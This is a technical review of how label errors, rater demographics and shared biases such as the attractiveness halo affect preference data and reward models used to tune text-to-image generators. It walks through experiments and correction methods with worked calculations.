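Suppose 60% of careful raters prefer image A because image B has malformed fingers. On small screens, 30% of the people who would prefer A miss the fingers and choose B, while 5% of those who would prefer B choose A by mistake. The total error rate is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 20%. A's recorded share of the votes falls to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 44%, so the learned reward gap changes from 0.41 in favour of A to 0.24 in favour of B. If errors had been random at the same 20% rate, A would still have received 56% of the votes.

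Errors that all favour the same image are most likely to reverse the majority when the vote is close. A 60% majority for image A disappears once 17% of its supporters mistakenly choose B, whereas a 90% majority disappears only at 44%. After a reversal, collecting more votes only makes the wrong order look more certain, as with a shared bias. Experiments that flip labels at random can't measure this effect.

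### Flipping labels in Pick-a-Pic

Zhang and colleagues reversed a random 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in Pick-a-Pic v2, then tuned SD1.5 and SDXL with ordinary Diffusion-DPO. The table shows the average ImageReward score of the tuned generators' pictures. "Gain kept" is the improvement over the untuned generator, as a share of the improvement from tuning with the original labels.

| Labels flipped | SD1.5 score | SD1.5 gain kept | SDXL score | SDXL gain kept | 1 − 2e |
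|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned generator | −0.15 | | 0.51 | | |
| 0% | 0.16 | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 65% | 0.79 | 78% | 80% |
| 20% | 0.00 | 48% | 0.70 | 53% | 60% |
| 30% | −0.05 | 32% | 0.66 | 42% | 40% |

The published table labels the last SDXL row 20%, but the accompanying text shows that it should be 30%.

The last column gives a simple prediction. When tuning starts, the generator favors neither image in a pair, so every pair has equal influence on it. If a share e of the labels are wrong, those pairs cancel out an equal share of correct ones, which leaves (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e of the original effect. The SDXL results are close to this prediction, but SD1.5 lost more than predicted. One likely reason is that wrong labels gain influence during training, because the loss is largest where the model disagrees with the label.

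The other scores for SD1.5 fell by similar proportions. PickScore, for example, dropped from 21.05 without flips to 20.72 with 30% of labels flipped, which leaves 30% of the gain. For SDXL, PickScore was 22.53 with 10% flipped, but Zhang and colleagues give the score without flips as 22.52 in one table and 22.62 in another, so it's unclear whether flipping 10% lowered it. They don't report the spread between training runs, so small differences may be chance.

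Tuning still helped when 30% of the labels were flipped, since the tuned generator's ImageReward score stayed above the untuned generator's −0.15. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect of flipping more labels as a "total deterioration" and point out that the score became negative at 30%, but zero has no special meaning on this scale.

The flips also add to an unknown number of existing errors. If a share e₀ of labels is already wrong and the researchers flip a share f at random, the new error rate is e₀ + f − 2e₀f, because flipping a wrong label corrects it. With 10% existing errors, 20% flips bring the total to 26%. SD1.5's score of 0.16 therefore already reflects some label errors. If 10% of the original labels were random errors, the simple prediction implies that clean labels would have raised ImageReward by 0.39 instead of 0.31.

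The scoring models have a similar problem, because ImageReward, PickScore and HPS (the first Human Preference Score) were also trained on crowd labels. The same models scored every condition, so the steady decline in scores is good evidence that random flips do damage. It is weak evidence of how much of the damage people would notice, because no one rated the images. Scores can also differ from visible quality. When Zhang and colleagues trained SD1.5 to imitate the winning images, its ImageReward score was 0.31, compared with 0.16 from Diffusion-DPO, but they judged the images to be low quality.

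### Flipping a machine judge's verdicts

Wang and colleagues found a milder loss when they tuned a newer generator, FLUX.1-dev, with reinforcement learning. In their method, Pref-GRPO, the generator makes eight images for a prompt and an AI judge compares every pair. An image's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. In one training run, the researchers reversed each verdict with a probability of 10%.

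| Measure | Untuned | Tuned, 10% flips | Tuned, no flips | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench | 61.30 | 67.92 | 69.46 | 81% |
| T2I-CompBench | 48.17 | 51.03 | 51.85 | 78% |
| GenEval | 62.92 | 70.12 | 70.53 | 95% |
| UnifiedReward | 3.04 | 3.22 | 3.26 | 82% |
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.90 | 23.02 | 80% |

UniGenBench, the team's own test, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade how well images follow 600 prompts. On all five measures, the generator kept more of its gain than SD1.5 did with 10% of labels flipped.

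Pref-GRPO has some protection against random errors. Each image's reward averages seven verdicts, so some of the flips cancel out. If the judge ranks the eight images consistently, rewards computed with 10% of the verdicts flipped still have a correlation of about 0.9 with the original ones. The flips also shrink the differences between rewards, but dividing by the group's standard deviation undoes this. The generator makes new images throughout training, so it isn't trained repeatedly on the same wrong label, as it can be with a fixed dataset.

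However, the experiment left the human labels behind the judge unchanged. Systematic errors in those labels could make the judge repeat a mistake in many comparisons, and averaging would not remove it. The result is therefore evidence about random noise in an AI judge and provides little evidence about errors in crowd data.

Wang and colleagues say that a 10% flip rate roughly matches how often people typically disagree about images, but they cite no source. Most of the available figures are higher. Two raters chose different images in 22% of HPDv2's test comparisons, and two ImageRewardDB annotators did so 35% of the time. The share of individual votes that go against the majority is 15% across HPDv2 and probably 23% to 35% for its four strongest generators.

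The share of flipped labels in HPDv3 might be close to 10%, because the "convergence" that Ma and colleagues report may mean that two raters disagree only about 12% of the time. But HPDv3 compares images of widely varying quality, while Pref-GRPO compares eight images from one generator. A more realistic test would flip more labels, mostly in pairs of images that are close in quality.

### Robust DPO and a known error rate

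If the error rate is known, a training procedure can subtract the expected effect of the errors. Chowdhury and colleagues do this for DPO, the language-model method on which Diffusion-DPO is based. Let L be the ordinary loss for a pair as labelled, and L_rev the loss if the label were reversed. Their robust loss is

[(1 − e) L − e L_rev] / (1 − 2e).

If the model scores the truly better image 2 points higher, L is 0.13 with a correct label and 2.13 with a wrong one. With e = 0.2, the robust loss is −0.54 for the correct label and 2.79 for the wrong one. Its average is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 ≈ 0.13, the same as L with error-free labels. In the example with a true vote share of 90%, the robust loss restores the learned gap from 1.05 to 2.20.

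Label smoothing, a common alternative, adds the second term instead of subtracting it. This treats every label as less certain, but it shrinks the gap in the example further, to 0.59.

The correction assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong and that the developer knows this chance. The developer can't estimate it from the votes, because a recorded share of 74% could come from a true share of 90% with 20% errors or a true share of 74% with none. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several rates and checking the results on held-out data, but held-out labels usually contain the same errors.

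In experiments on film reviews and chatbot answers, robust DPO held up better under added noise than ordinary DPO and label smoothing did. The benefit for images looks much smaller. When Zhang and colleagues tested the method on SD1.5, it scored only 0.03 to 0.06 higher on ImageReward than ordinary Diffusion-DPO at each flip rate. They also write that it brings no improvement on real data, although their results show small gains on most measures.

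The formula suggests one reason for the small effect. When tuning starts, the model favors neither image, so the robust loss multiplies every training step by 1 / (1 − 2e) without changing its direction. The robust loss differs from ordinary DPO in other ways only after the model has learned sizeable gaps between the images.

### HPSv3's learned spread

HPSv3, the reward model trained on HPDv3, predicts an average score μ and a spread σ for each image, so it doesn't need a known error rate. It treats each image's score as a draw from a normal distribution with these values. The probability that image 1 beats image 2 is sigmoid(r₁ − r₂) averaged over all possible draws of their scores, r₁ and r₂. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded winner.

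A wide spread in the scores brings the prediction closer to 50%. If the average scores differ by 2, the probability is 88% with no spread and about 77% with a spread of 1.5 on each score. The loss for a label that contradicts the scores then falls from 2.13 to about 1.5, so the label does less damage.

This approach assumes that unreliable labels can be predicted from the image or the prompt. That is plausible when the image or prompt is confusing, but a picture contains no sign of an accidental click. The model also gives each image a single spread, so it can't directly represent an image that is hard to compare with one rival and easy to compare with another. It doesn't distinguish errors from honest disagreement either.

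The spread raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.2 points, depending on the test set. Ma and colleagues' user study doesn't isolate its effect, because it compared complete image-selection systems that used different reward models.

### Adaptive-DPO's weights

Adaptive-DPO, from Zhang and colleagues, assumes that a model learns the majority's preferences first and can then recognise labels that don't fit. The method keeps running averages of the generator's earlier versions. For each pair, let ℓ measure how far tuning has moved a version towards the recorded winner. The method calculates

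- c = 1 − the average of sigmoid(ρℓ) over the versions, which is high if they contradict the label (ρ is a scaling constant)
- s = the variance of ℓ between the versions, which is high if their predictions are unstable
- u = s × c
- weight = 1 / (1 + k u), where k is 10 for SD1.5 and 1 for SDXL.

With k = 10 and s = 0.5, a label that the versions contradict (c = 0.9) has a weight of 0.18, and one they support (c = 0.1) has a weight of 0.67. The method multiplies the pair's loss by this weight and sets a wider margin for labels it treats as reliable.

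Zhang and colleagues call c "intra-annotator confidence" and s "inter-annotator stability", but both compare versions of a model rather than human annotators. Because u is a product, a wrong label that every version contradicts to exactly the same degree would keep its full weight.

These are the ImageReward scores for SD1.5:

| Labels flipped | Diffusion-DPO | Robust DPO | Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
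| 0% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.31 |

When 30% of the labels were flipped, Adaptive-DPO kept 79% of its gain, compared with 32% for ordinary Diffusion-DPO. It also did much better without flips, and its score with 30% flipped was higher than Diffusion-DPO's on the original labels. On SDXL without flips, its advantage was smaller (0.95 versus 0.87).

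Suppressing wrong labels may not fully explain the results. Zhang and colleagues tried four formulas that lower the weight as u rises, and the ImageReward scores ranged from 0.07, worse than ordinary Diffusion-DPO, to 0.43. The choice of formula therefore matters a great deal, perhaps because it also changes how strongly training uses the remaining pairs.

A simpler alternative came fairly close. The team trained ordinary Diffusion-DPO on the majority vote of the human label and four automatic scorers. This scored 0.32 on ImageReward, but ImageReward was one of the four scorers.

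### Filtering out close pairs

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, discard almost the whole dataset. Their method, FiFA, ranks every pair by

|r_winner − r_loser| + α × prompt quality + γ × log(distance to similar prompts),

and keeps the top 5,000 of Pick-a-Pic v2's roughly 850,000 pairs. The scores r come from PickScore and the prompt quality from a language model. The last term favours unusual prompts, and a cap of five pairs per prompt (ten if there would otherwise be too few pairs) limits repetition.

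The method relies on unreliable labels belonging mostly to close pairs, which is a good assumption for ambiguity but a poor one for random errors. The first term is an absolute value, so it doesn't depend on which image won, and a pair with a large gap ranks equally high whether its label is correct or wrong. If 20% of the labels were random errors, about 20% of the selected labels would be too.

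On SD1.5, the filtered pairs raised PickScore to 21.64, compared with 21.19 for the full dataset. On SDXL, the scores were almost equal, at 22.76 and 22.73, but training on the filtered pairs took 18 GPU hours instead of 1,760. The scorer used for filtering also affected the results. When Yang and colleagues filtered HPDv2 with HPSv2 instead, SD1.5's HPSv2 score rose from 26.46 to 27.03, while its PickScore stayed at 20.9.

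### Correcting machine labels with human ones

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* introduces DeDPO, which corrects errors in labels from an AI model. In the main experiments, people labelled 1,250 pairs, and Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts images and text, labelled another 3,750. The loss is

average of L(machine label) over all pairs
+ average of [L(human label) − L(machine label)] over the human-labelled pairs.

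The second line estimates how far the machine's labels distort the loss and removes that distortion. This is equivalent to changing the training target for image A, which is normally 1 if A won and 0 if it lost. The researchers fill each training batch with equal numbers of human-labelled and machine-labelled pairs. If a person chose A and the machine chose B, the target for A becomes 2. The extra 1 offsets one similar machine error among the pairs that no person checked.

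DeDPO assumes that the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of all pairs and that the human labels are correct. It can therefore handle systematic errors in the machine labels, but any errors or biases in the human labels remain.

| Training labels | SD1.5 PickScore | SDXL PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 machine, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| The same mix with DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
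| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

These results are for Pick-a-Pic, where the machine agreed with people on about 83% of the pairs. On HPDv2, where agreement was about 93%, correction raised PickScore by only 0.02 to 0.03. The researchers had picked the pairs with PickScore, which probably made the human labels cleaner than usual, but they report that the advantage persisted on an unfiltered sample.

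They also randomly reversed some of the labels on the machine-labelled pairs. When only half of these labels were correct, SD1.5 scored 21.65 with DeDPO and 21.56 without it. Both scores are below the 21.76 from the human labels alone, so discarding the machine labels would have been better. DeDPO's correction is right on average, but labels that are wrong half the time still add noise.

### Which gains human raters confirmed

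Robust DPO has no human ratings on images in these experiments, and Zhang and colleagues evaluated Adaptive-DPO only with automatic scores. FiFA and DeDPO both have new ratings from people:

| Comparison | Overall preference | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| FiFA against SDXL tuned on all of Pick-a-Pic v2 | 54.8% to 37.0%, the rest undecided | Pairs, mix of prompts, training settings |
| DeDPO against the uncorrected mix of labels | 54.1% without ties (interval 50.4% to 57.7%) | The correction |

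To evaluate FiFA, three annotators compared pictures for each of 400 prompts. Excluding undecided results, they preferred FiFA about 60% of the time. Even if only the prompts are treated as independent, the margin of error is about five points, so the preference is real. But FiFA also selects better and more varied prompts, and the model it was compared with was a public release trained with different settings. The ratings therefore show that the method works as a whole, but not that better labels were the reason.

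Changing the loss can produce a similar win without cleaning any labels. *Aligning Diffusion Models with Noise-Conditioned Perception* reports that its model, trained on the same Pick-a-Pic data with a different loss, was preferred 60.8% of the time over the released SDXL model tuned with Diffusion-DPO. The new loss compares images using the generator's internal features, which reflect image content better than the raw noise does.

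The DeDPO comparison is a cleaner test because both generators were tuned on the same human and machine labels. About 20 raters judged around 800 pairs without knowing which method made each picture. They preferred DeDPO's visual quality 57.3% of the time, with an interval from 53.7% to 60.8%. The result for prompt following, 53.4%, was not statistically significant.

These intervals treat every vote as independent. If votes by the same rater had a correlation of 0.02, the interval for overall preference would run from about 49% to 59%, while the one for visual quality would still exclude 50%. Among these remedies' gains, DeDPO's improvement in visual quality has the best support from human raters. But that result concerns a machine's mistakes, and no one has tested with human raters whether any method repairs random errors in crowd labels.

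### Errors or tastes

Whether Adaptive-DPO's weights suppress errors or people's tastes depends on how one-sided the preferences are.

Suppose 5% of labels are random errors that record a vote for the wrong image. If 80% of people prefer image A, 23% of the labels are for B. People who prefer B contribute 19 percentage points (0.2 × 0.95), and errors by people who prefer A contribute 4 (0.8 × 0.05). So 83% of the minority labels record a real preference. If 99% of people prefer A, 84% of the minority labels are errors.

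A minority label is more likely to be an error than an honest choice only if p, the share of people who prefer the other image, is greater than 1 − e, where e is the error rate. With 5% errors, more than 95% of people would have to prefer the other image. Raters disagree about pairs from similar generators so often that few pairs are that one-sided. Unless careless errors are much more common than 5%, down-weighting minority labels in such data mostly removes real differences in taste.

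Giving minority votes less weight can also overstate the majority's preference. In the 80% example, label errors reduce the learned gap from 1.39 to 1.21. Giving the minority votes a fifth of their normal weight then raises it to 2.82, as if 94% of people preferred A rather than 80%.

Zhang and colleagues checked their measure, u, against known errors by flipping 20% of the labels. Flipped labels were more common at higher values of u. This shows that u can detect artificial errors, but it does not establish what the other high-u labels represent. Random flips affect obvious and close pairs alike, while honest minority votes are mostly on close pairs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real minority labels depend on factors such as how difficult the comparison is.

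*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) presents a method for language models that treats each label as a mixture of clean, flipped and tied, based on how strongly the current model supports it. Training reinforces the label to the extent that it seems clean, reverses it to the extent that it seems flipped, and narrows the gap to the extent that the pair seems tied. Averaged over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the method won 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, while the next best method won 55.5%. Separating ties from flips should make training less likely to confidently reverse labels on close pairs. But a label that reflects a person's strong and unusual preference would still look flipped, and training would then push towards the opposite of what that person wanted.

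Asking the same raters again would help distinguish labeling errors from differences in taste. Researchers could collect labels, use Adaptive-DPO to identify which ones to down-weight, and show those pairs to the same people a few weeks later with the sides swapped. If errors were independent and occurred 5% of the time, and preferences were stable, raters would reverse 95% of the labels that had been errors and 5% of those that had matched their preferences. If the down-weighted labels had the same mix as in the 80% example, raters would reverse only about 21% of them.

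## Who the raters are and whose taste is recorded

Even labels without errors record only the taste of the people who gave them. If those people differ from the public that a developer wants to please, the labels have a rater skew. The makers of the main datasets describe their raters in very uneven detail:

| Dataset | Gender | Age | Education or occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 | 32 women, 25 men | 13 aged 18 to 25, 37 aged 25 to 35, 7 aged 35 or above | 42 college, 8 university, 7 neither |
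| HPDv3, hired annotators | 56% women | 89% aged 18 to 40; largest group 21 to 30 (39%) | Students, freelancers, artists, teachers, engineers |
| ImageRewardDB | Unknown | Unknown | Most have at least college-level education |
| Pick-a-Pic | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

HPDv2 has the clearest account of its raters. Wu and colleagues employed 57 contractors. Fifty labelers ranked the images, and seven checkers reviewed the rankings. The published figures combine the two groups, so the exact make-up of the 50 labelers is uncertain. None had special training in art. Hiring left some room for unusual taste, because candidates whose test rankings differed from the checkers' could still get the job by explaining their choices well.

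Ma and colleagues report the table's HPDv3 figures in their supplement but contradict them in their limitations section, where they write that information about annotators' age, ethnicity, expertise and culture was "not collected or utilized". They also present the young annotator pool as an advantage because it captures "the preferences of fashion-conscious consumers", a much narrower group than the "human preference" in the dataset's name suggests. The figures don't cover the Midjourney users who supplied some of the labels.

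ImageRewardDB's annotators probably read Chinese, since they received Chinese translations of the prompts. Pick-a-Pic's users were self-selected, so the data probably overrepresent enthusiasts. HPDv1 had similar volunteers. In its datasheet, *Human Preference Score* (2023) describes the data as biased towards people active on one Discord server, but also states that there are no tasks for which the data should not be used.

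### When a skew changes the result

Rater skew matters only if the groups differ in taste on the pairs in question. In an invented example, 70% of people under 35 prefer image A, but only 40% of older people do. If a share w of the raters is under 35, A's vote share is

0.7w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.3w.

Suppose 70% of people under 35 prefer image A to image B, but only 40% of older people do. A then wins if more than a third of the raters are under 35. In a pool like HPDv2's, where about 88% of raters are under 35, A gets about 66% of the votes. If only a quarter of the developer's intended audience is under 35, 47.5% of that audience prefers A, so B should win.

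The error in the vote share equals the difference in the groups' make-up times the difference in their taste, here (0.88 − 0.25) × 0.3 = 19 points. If 70% of each group had preferred A, the error would be zero whatever the raters' ages. When both groups strongly prefer the same image, a skew in the raters' ages changes the margin but not the winner. With preferences of 95% and 85%, for example, A's share falls from 94% to 87.5%.

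Reweighting corrects the skew by counting each vote in proportion to

weight = group's share of the target public / group's share of the raters.

Younger raters' votes get a weight of 0.25 / 0.88 = 0.28 and older raters' votes get 0.75 / 0.12 = 6.25, which restores the 47.5%. In training, the developer multiplies each pair's loss by the weight of the person who labelled it. Weighting reduces precision because a few votes carry most of the weight. In this example, 100 votes are only as informative as about 21 equally weighted ones. In HPDv2, seven people would account for three quarters of the total weight, and some of them may be checkers who ranked nothing.

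Reweighting can't correct for a group with no raters, because the group's weight would require dividing by zero. Suppose 60% of the raters prefer image A, but a group that makes up 30% of the target public never voted. A's true share could be anywhere from 42% (0.7 × 0.6), if nobody in the missing group prefers A, to 72%, if everyone does. The same problem appears in the theory behind *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, which corrects machine labels with a sample of human ones. Its guarantee requires bounded weights, so every kind of pair must have some minimum chance of getting a human label.

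Failing to record which group each rater belongs to is just as serious. A 66% vote could come from two groups that disagree or from a population in which every group leans the same way, and the two cases need different corrections. Vote totals like HPDv2's don't show which case applies, and they can't be reweighted without knowing which group each vote came from. Even with good records, reweighting assumes that older people who rate images share the taste of older people who don't.

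### Direct evidence of group differences

When two groups judge the same pairs of images, agreement rates can show how far apart their tastes are. If a fraction p of one group and a fraction q of the other prefer the first image in a pair, two people from different groups agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Subtracting this rate from the average of the two within-group agreement rates gives (p − q)².

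Xu and colleagues reported agreement rates of 71.2% among the researchers, 65.3% among the annotators and 65.3% between the groups. The average within-group rate, 68.25%, is about 3 points higher than the between-group rate, so the share of each group preferring a given image typically differed by √0.03, or 17 points. That would be enough to reverse the majority preference in many close pairs. However, the published agreement rates have spreads of 6 to 11 points, so the real difference could be zero. Any difference could also arise because the researchers wrote the criteria, rather than because the groups' tastes differ.

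Parthasarathy and colleagues compared AI researchers' ratings with college students', but their data can't show whether the groups differ. The two groups' ratings correlated at 0.75 to 0.88 across attributes, but only one researcher rated each pair, so this can't be compared with how well researchers agree with each other. Even the lowest kappa, 0.34, could reflect different tastes or just the usual disagreement between two people. Students and AI researchers are also a narrow sample of the public.

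Less direct evidence comes from reward models. Ma and colleagues trained the same network on three datasets separately and tested each version on all three:

| Trained on | Accuracy on ImageRewardDB | Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic | Accuracy on HPDv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | 65.5% | 64.4% | 80.5% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0% | 70.6% | 80.2% |
| HPDv2 | 62.6% | 64.4% | 82.3% |

Each version predicts its own raters best, by 2 to 6 points. Differences in taste would produce this pattern, but so would differences in prompts, generators and instructions, and the experiment can't separate them.

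The evidence on age and culture is mostly anecdotal. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), people from several countries judged pictures of their own cultures. In the South Korean group, only the youngest participant found several images demeaning, partly because of how they showed double eyelids. The researchers suggest that younger Koreans may be more sensitive to such portrayals, but one person is too few to establish an age effect.

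*CulturalFrames* (2025) documents its annotators better, reporting their number, average age and gender split in each of ten countries. The annotators were 78% male in Chile and 32% male in China, and their average age ranged from 31 in Chile to 44 in Japan. A simple comparison between two of these countries could therefore reflect differences in gender or age instead of culture.

None of these studies gives an effect size for age, gender or culture on ordinary preference pairs, so there is too little evidence to say whether HPDv2 would have different winners if its raters had been older or from another country. For a single close pair, a study would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Estimating the average difference over many pairs would need fewer people, since each person could judge hundreds of pairs.

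### Scorers built for particular communities

A developer can also ask a specific group what it wants instead of trying to represent everyone. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes this approach for three disability organisations, which represent people with vision impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and little people in the United States.

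Each organisation had one lead, who rated the images after consulting widely. The lead for vision impairment, for example, held a workshop with 16 people and then consulted more than 50 others on visits to Kenyan schools and colleges. Each community assembled 400 photographs that showed how it wanted to appear. The researchers turned 100 of the photographs' descriptions into prompts, ran each prompt through three generators, and asked the lead to rate the roughly 300 images from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good).

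The leads rated each image on its own because they had found it difficult to choose between two, as preference pairs require. One image might show a disabled person as childlike while another left out the disability altogether, and the leads couldn't consistently call either one worse.

The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of Phi-4-Multimodal, a small model that accepts images and text, on each lead's ratings. They tested the copies on 90 to 120 new images per community, rated by the same leads. The table gives Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings match. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.50 means 75% of image pairs are in the same order in both rankings, and a tau of 0 means 50% are.

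| Scorer | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Little people, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| HPSv2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| LLaVAScore (match to the prompt) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal without fine-tuning | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

HPSv2, trained on HPDv2's general preferences, was close to useless for ranking images of short-statured people in Kenya. A few hundred targeted ratings clearly improved Phi-4-Multimodal in all three communities. Its lead over LLaVAScore is less certain because it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

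The scorers worked better as filters. The unmodified model let through 95% to 100% of the images that the leads had rated poor, while the community scorers let through 20% to 50% of them and kept 69% to 90% of the good ones. The community scorers may not work on grossly offensive images, because the researchers removed most of those before the leads saw them.

Each community has only one rater, its lead, so the ratings can't be used to measure how much members disagree. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that the lead speaks for the community by agreement and isn't meant to represent a random sample of it. Their argument addresses whose taste the scorer should learn, but not whether the lead's ratings are reliable.

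To check reliability, the lead for vision impairment rated some of the images again six months later. The weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54, which is moderate agreement. This kappa penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, and most of the changes were by one grade. In several cases the lead lowered a rating after noticing a flaw, such as an implausible guide dog or a blindfold. The researchers interpret the changes as refined judgment rather than random noise. The distinction matters little for a training target, because if the lead missed a blindfold in the first round, that rating is still a label error.

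The scorer for this community reached a weighted kappa of 0.24 with the lead's ratings, well below the lead's agreement of 0.54 with their own earlier ratings. A scorer could exceed 0.54. If each rating is a stable opinion plus independent noise, a scorer that knew the stable opinion would correlate with single ratings at about √0.54, or 0.73.

### One universal score or many

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that training towards a universal standard of beauty narrows artistic expression. The target is "an imaginary, abstract person", and the tuned generator may override what an actual user asks for. They worry that users will then adjust their taste to match its output, which they call "reversed alignment".

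One test of reward models used 300 ordinary captions, rewritten to request qualities that raters usually dislike, such as bad lighting or clashing colours. Generators made one image from each original caption and one from its rewritten version. Each reward model then picked the image it scored as the better match for the rewritten prompt. An AI judge, whose ratings agreed well with people's (kappa 0.80), supplied the correct answers. CLIP-L, a network trained only to match images with text, was right 91.3% of the time. PickScore reached 85.1%, ImageReward 76.2%, HPSv2.1 56.5% and HPSv3 only 38.1%.

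HPSv3 did no better with emotions. Given a prompt for an angry face, it scored the angry version of a picture higher than the happy one only 19% of the time. It gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while attractive AI-generated images often score between 10 and 15.

These results are strong evidence that HPSv3 gives too little weight to unusual requests. They are weaker evidence against universal scores, since PickScore is also a single score for everyone and did nearly as well as CLIP-L. PickScore may have done better than HPSv3 because Pick-a-Pic's users were judging pictures they had asked for themselves, while HPDv3's annotators were told not to judge by prompt match alone. Most raters might well choose the badly lit image if the prompt plainly asked for bad lighting. The test can't show whether they would, because nobody rated which image they preferred.

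Guo and colleagues also blame HPDv3's young raters and its entry test, which does favour conventional taste. Their claim that its 95% confidence filter discards disagreement is less convincing, because a pair with a 12 to 7 vote can pass it.

An average target is a sensible default because a generator often has no information about its user. Suppose the two age groups in the earlier example are equally large. Giving everyone image A would satisfy 55% of people, the most that any single choice can. If the generator had each user's age group, it could give A to younger people and B to older ones, which would satisfy 65%. Guo and colleagues also accept general preferences as a default, provided explicit requests override them.

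Personalized reward models try to gain those extra points for individuals. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, score every image on 50 shared visual dimensions and give each user a set of weights, so that

reward for user u = (G + b_u) · s,

where s is the list of the image's 50 scores, G holds the average weights for all users and b_u holds user u's deviations from them. The dot means multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the results. Fitting uses the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on large deviations, so a user with few recorded choices stays close to the average. The universal score thus survives as the starting point for each personal one.

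Bai and colleagues tested the method on 631 real Pick-a-Pic users. For those with 31 to 60 training pairs, it predicted 77.1% of held-out choices, compared with 69.3% when everyone shared the same weights. This is better evidence of differences in taste than any of the group comparisons above, because everyone used the same application and the method compares each person's choices with their own earlier ones. But in Pick-a-Pic, the winning image carries over to the next pair. If a user's training and test pairs came from the same sessions, some of the gain may come from learning which images the user had already chosen. Testing on prompts that the user wrote on a different day would rule this out.

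The personal reward can also guide a generator without retraining it, by adjusting the random noise the picture starts from. Bai and colleagues report that the resulting pictures won 63.0% of comparisons with those from the non-personalized generator.

Real choice histories are scarce, and *PrefGen* (2025) supplements a subset of Pick-a-Pic with artificial users, which are AI agents each instructed to have a distinct taste. These users are cheap and consistent, but their tastes vary only in ways the agents' designers and models provide for. They can help train a personalized generator, but they can't be used to learn what a group missing from the human data would have preferred.

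## Shared biases about the people in the picture

Raters who differ in age, country and taste can still share biases about the people in a picture. One is the attractiveness halo effect, a tendency to credit good-looking people with other good qualities, such as kindness or intelligence. If raters also rate a picture more highly because the person in it is good-looking, tuning on their choices will produce prettier people even when the developer wanted more faithful pictures.

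### Ranking real and generated faces

In the face study by Mannering and colleagues, 47 participants each ranked 20 sets of two real photographs and two generated images, either by fidelity or by aesthetic preference. They then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

In each set, the researchers subtracted the attractiveness grade of the lower-ranked real photograph from that of the higher-ranked one, then averaged these differences for each participant. If looks played no part, the averages would scatter around zero, and the chance of averages at least this high (the p-value) would be 0.0018 for the fidelity wording and 0.0006 for the aesthetic wording.

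The evidence that wording matters is weaker, with a p-value of 0.028 in a one-sided test for a stronger effect under the aesthetic wording. If the true difference is as large as the observed one, a repeat with 47 people would reach significance in an ordinary two-sided test only about half the time. With about 100 people, that chance would rise to 80%.

Participants graded the attractiveness of faces they had already ranked, so ranking a face highly may have raised its grade. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Grades from a separate group would avoid it.

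### A simulated leaderboard

Public leaderboards such as LMArena turn people's votes into Elo ratings, the rating scale used in chess. A model that leads another by d points is expected to win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them. This is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, with about 174 Elo points equal to a Bradley-Terry score gap of 1.

Mannering and colleagues replayed their participants' choices as matches between a team of real faces and a team of generated ones, 10,000 times in random order. They did this once with unattractive real faces against attractive generated ones, and once with the advantage reversed:

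| Instruction | Generated faces 33.8 points more attractive | Real faces 9.8 points more attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Generated lead by 117 Elo points | Generated lead by 3 |
| Aesthetic preference | Generated lead by 131 | Real lead by 24 |
| Both groups | Generated lead by 124 | Real lead by 12 |

A 124-point lead corresponds to about 67% of the votes. The result differs between the two columns by 155 points under the aesthetic wording and by 115 under the fidelity wording, so asking about fidelity reduced the influence of attractiveness by roughly a quarter.

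Mannering and colleagues conclude that attractiveness can override fidelity, assuming that real photographs are the more faithful images. But a straight line through the two combined results puts the generated faces about 19 points ahead at equal attractiveness. Participants apparently didn't favor the photographs for being real, perhaps because they couldn't see the difference. An automatic detector rated the generated images as more likely to be fake in 87 of the 100 sets, but a detector can pick up traces that people miss. If the two kinds of image looked equally faithful to participants, attractiveness decided the matches without overriding fidelity.

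The researchers also picked the teams for their attractiveness, and they present the simulation as an illustration of a possible weakness in leaderboards, not a measurement of any real leaderboard. The standard error of 0.6 points on each rating reflects only variation from the random order of the matches, not the uncertainty from asking just 47 people.

### The same leaning in reward models

To test reward models, the team took 100 photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity faces labelled with 40 attributes, one of which is "attractive". An editing network strengthened or weakened one attribute at a time, which produced 16,000 images. The researchers then measured how closely each model's scores followed the strength of the edit:

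| Model | Correlation with "attractive" | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 (a later version of HPSv2) | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractive |
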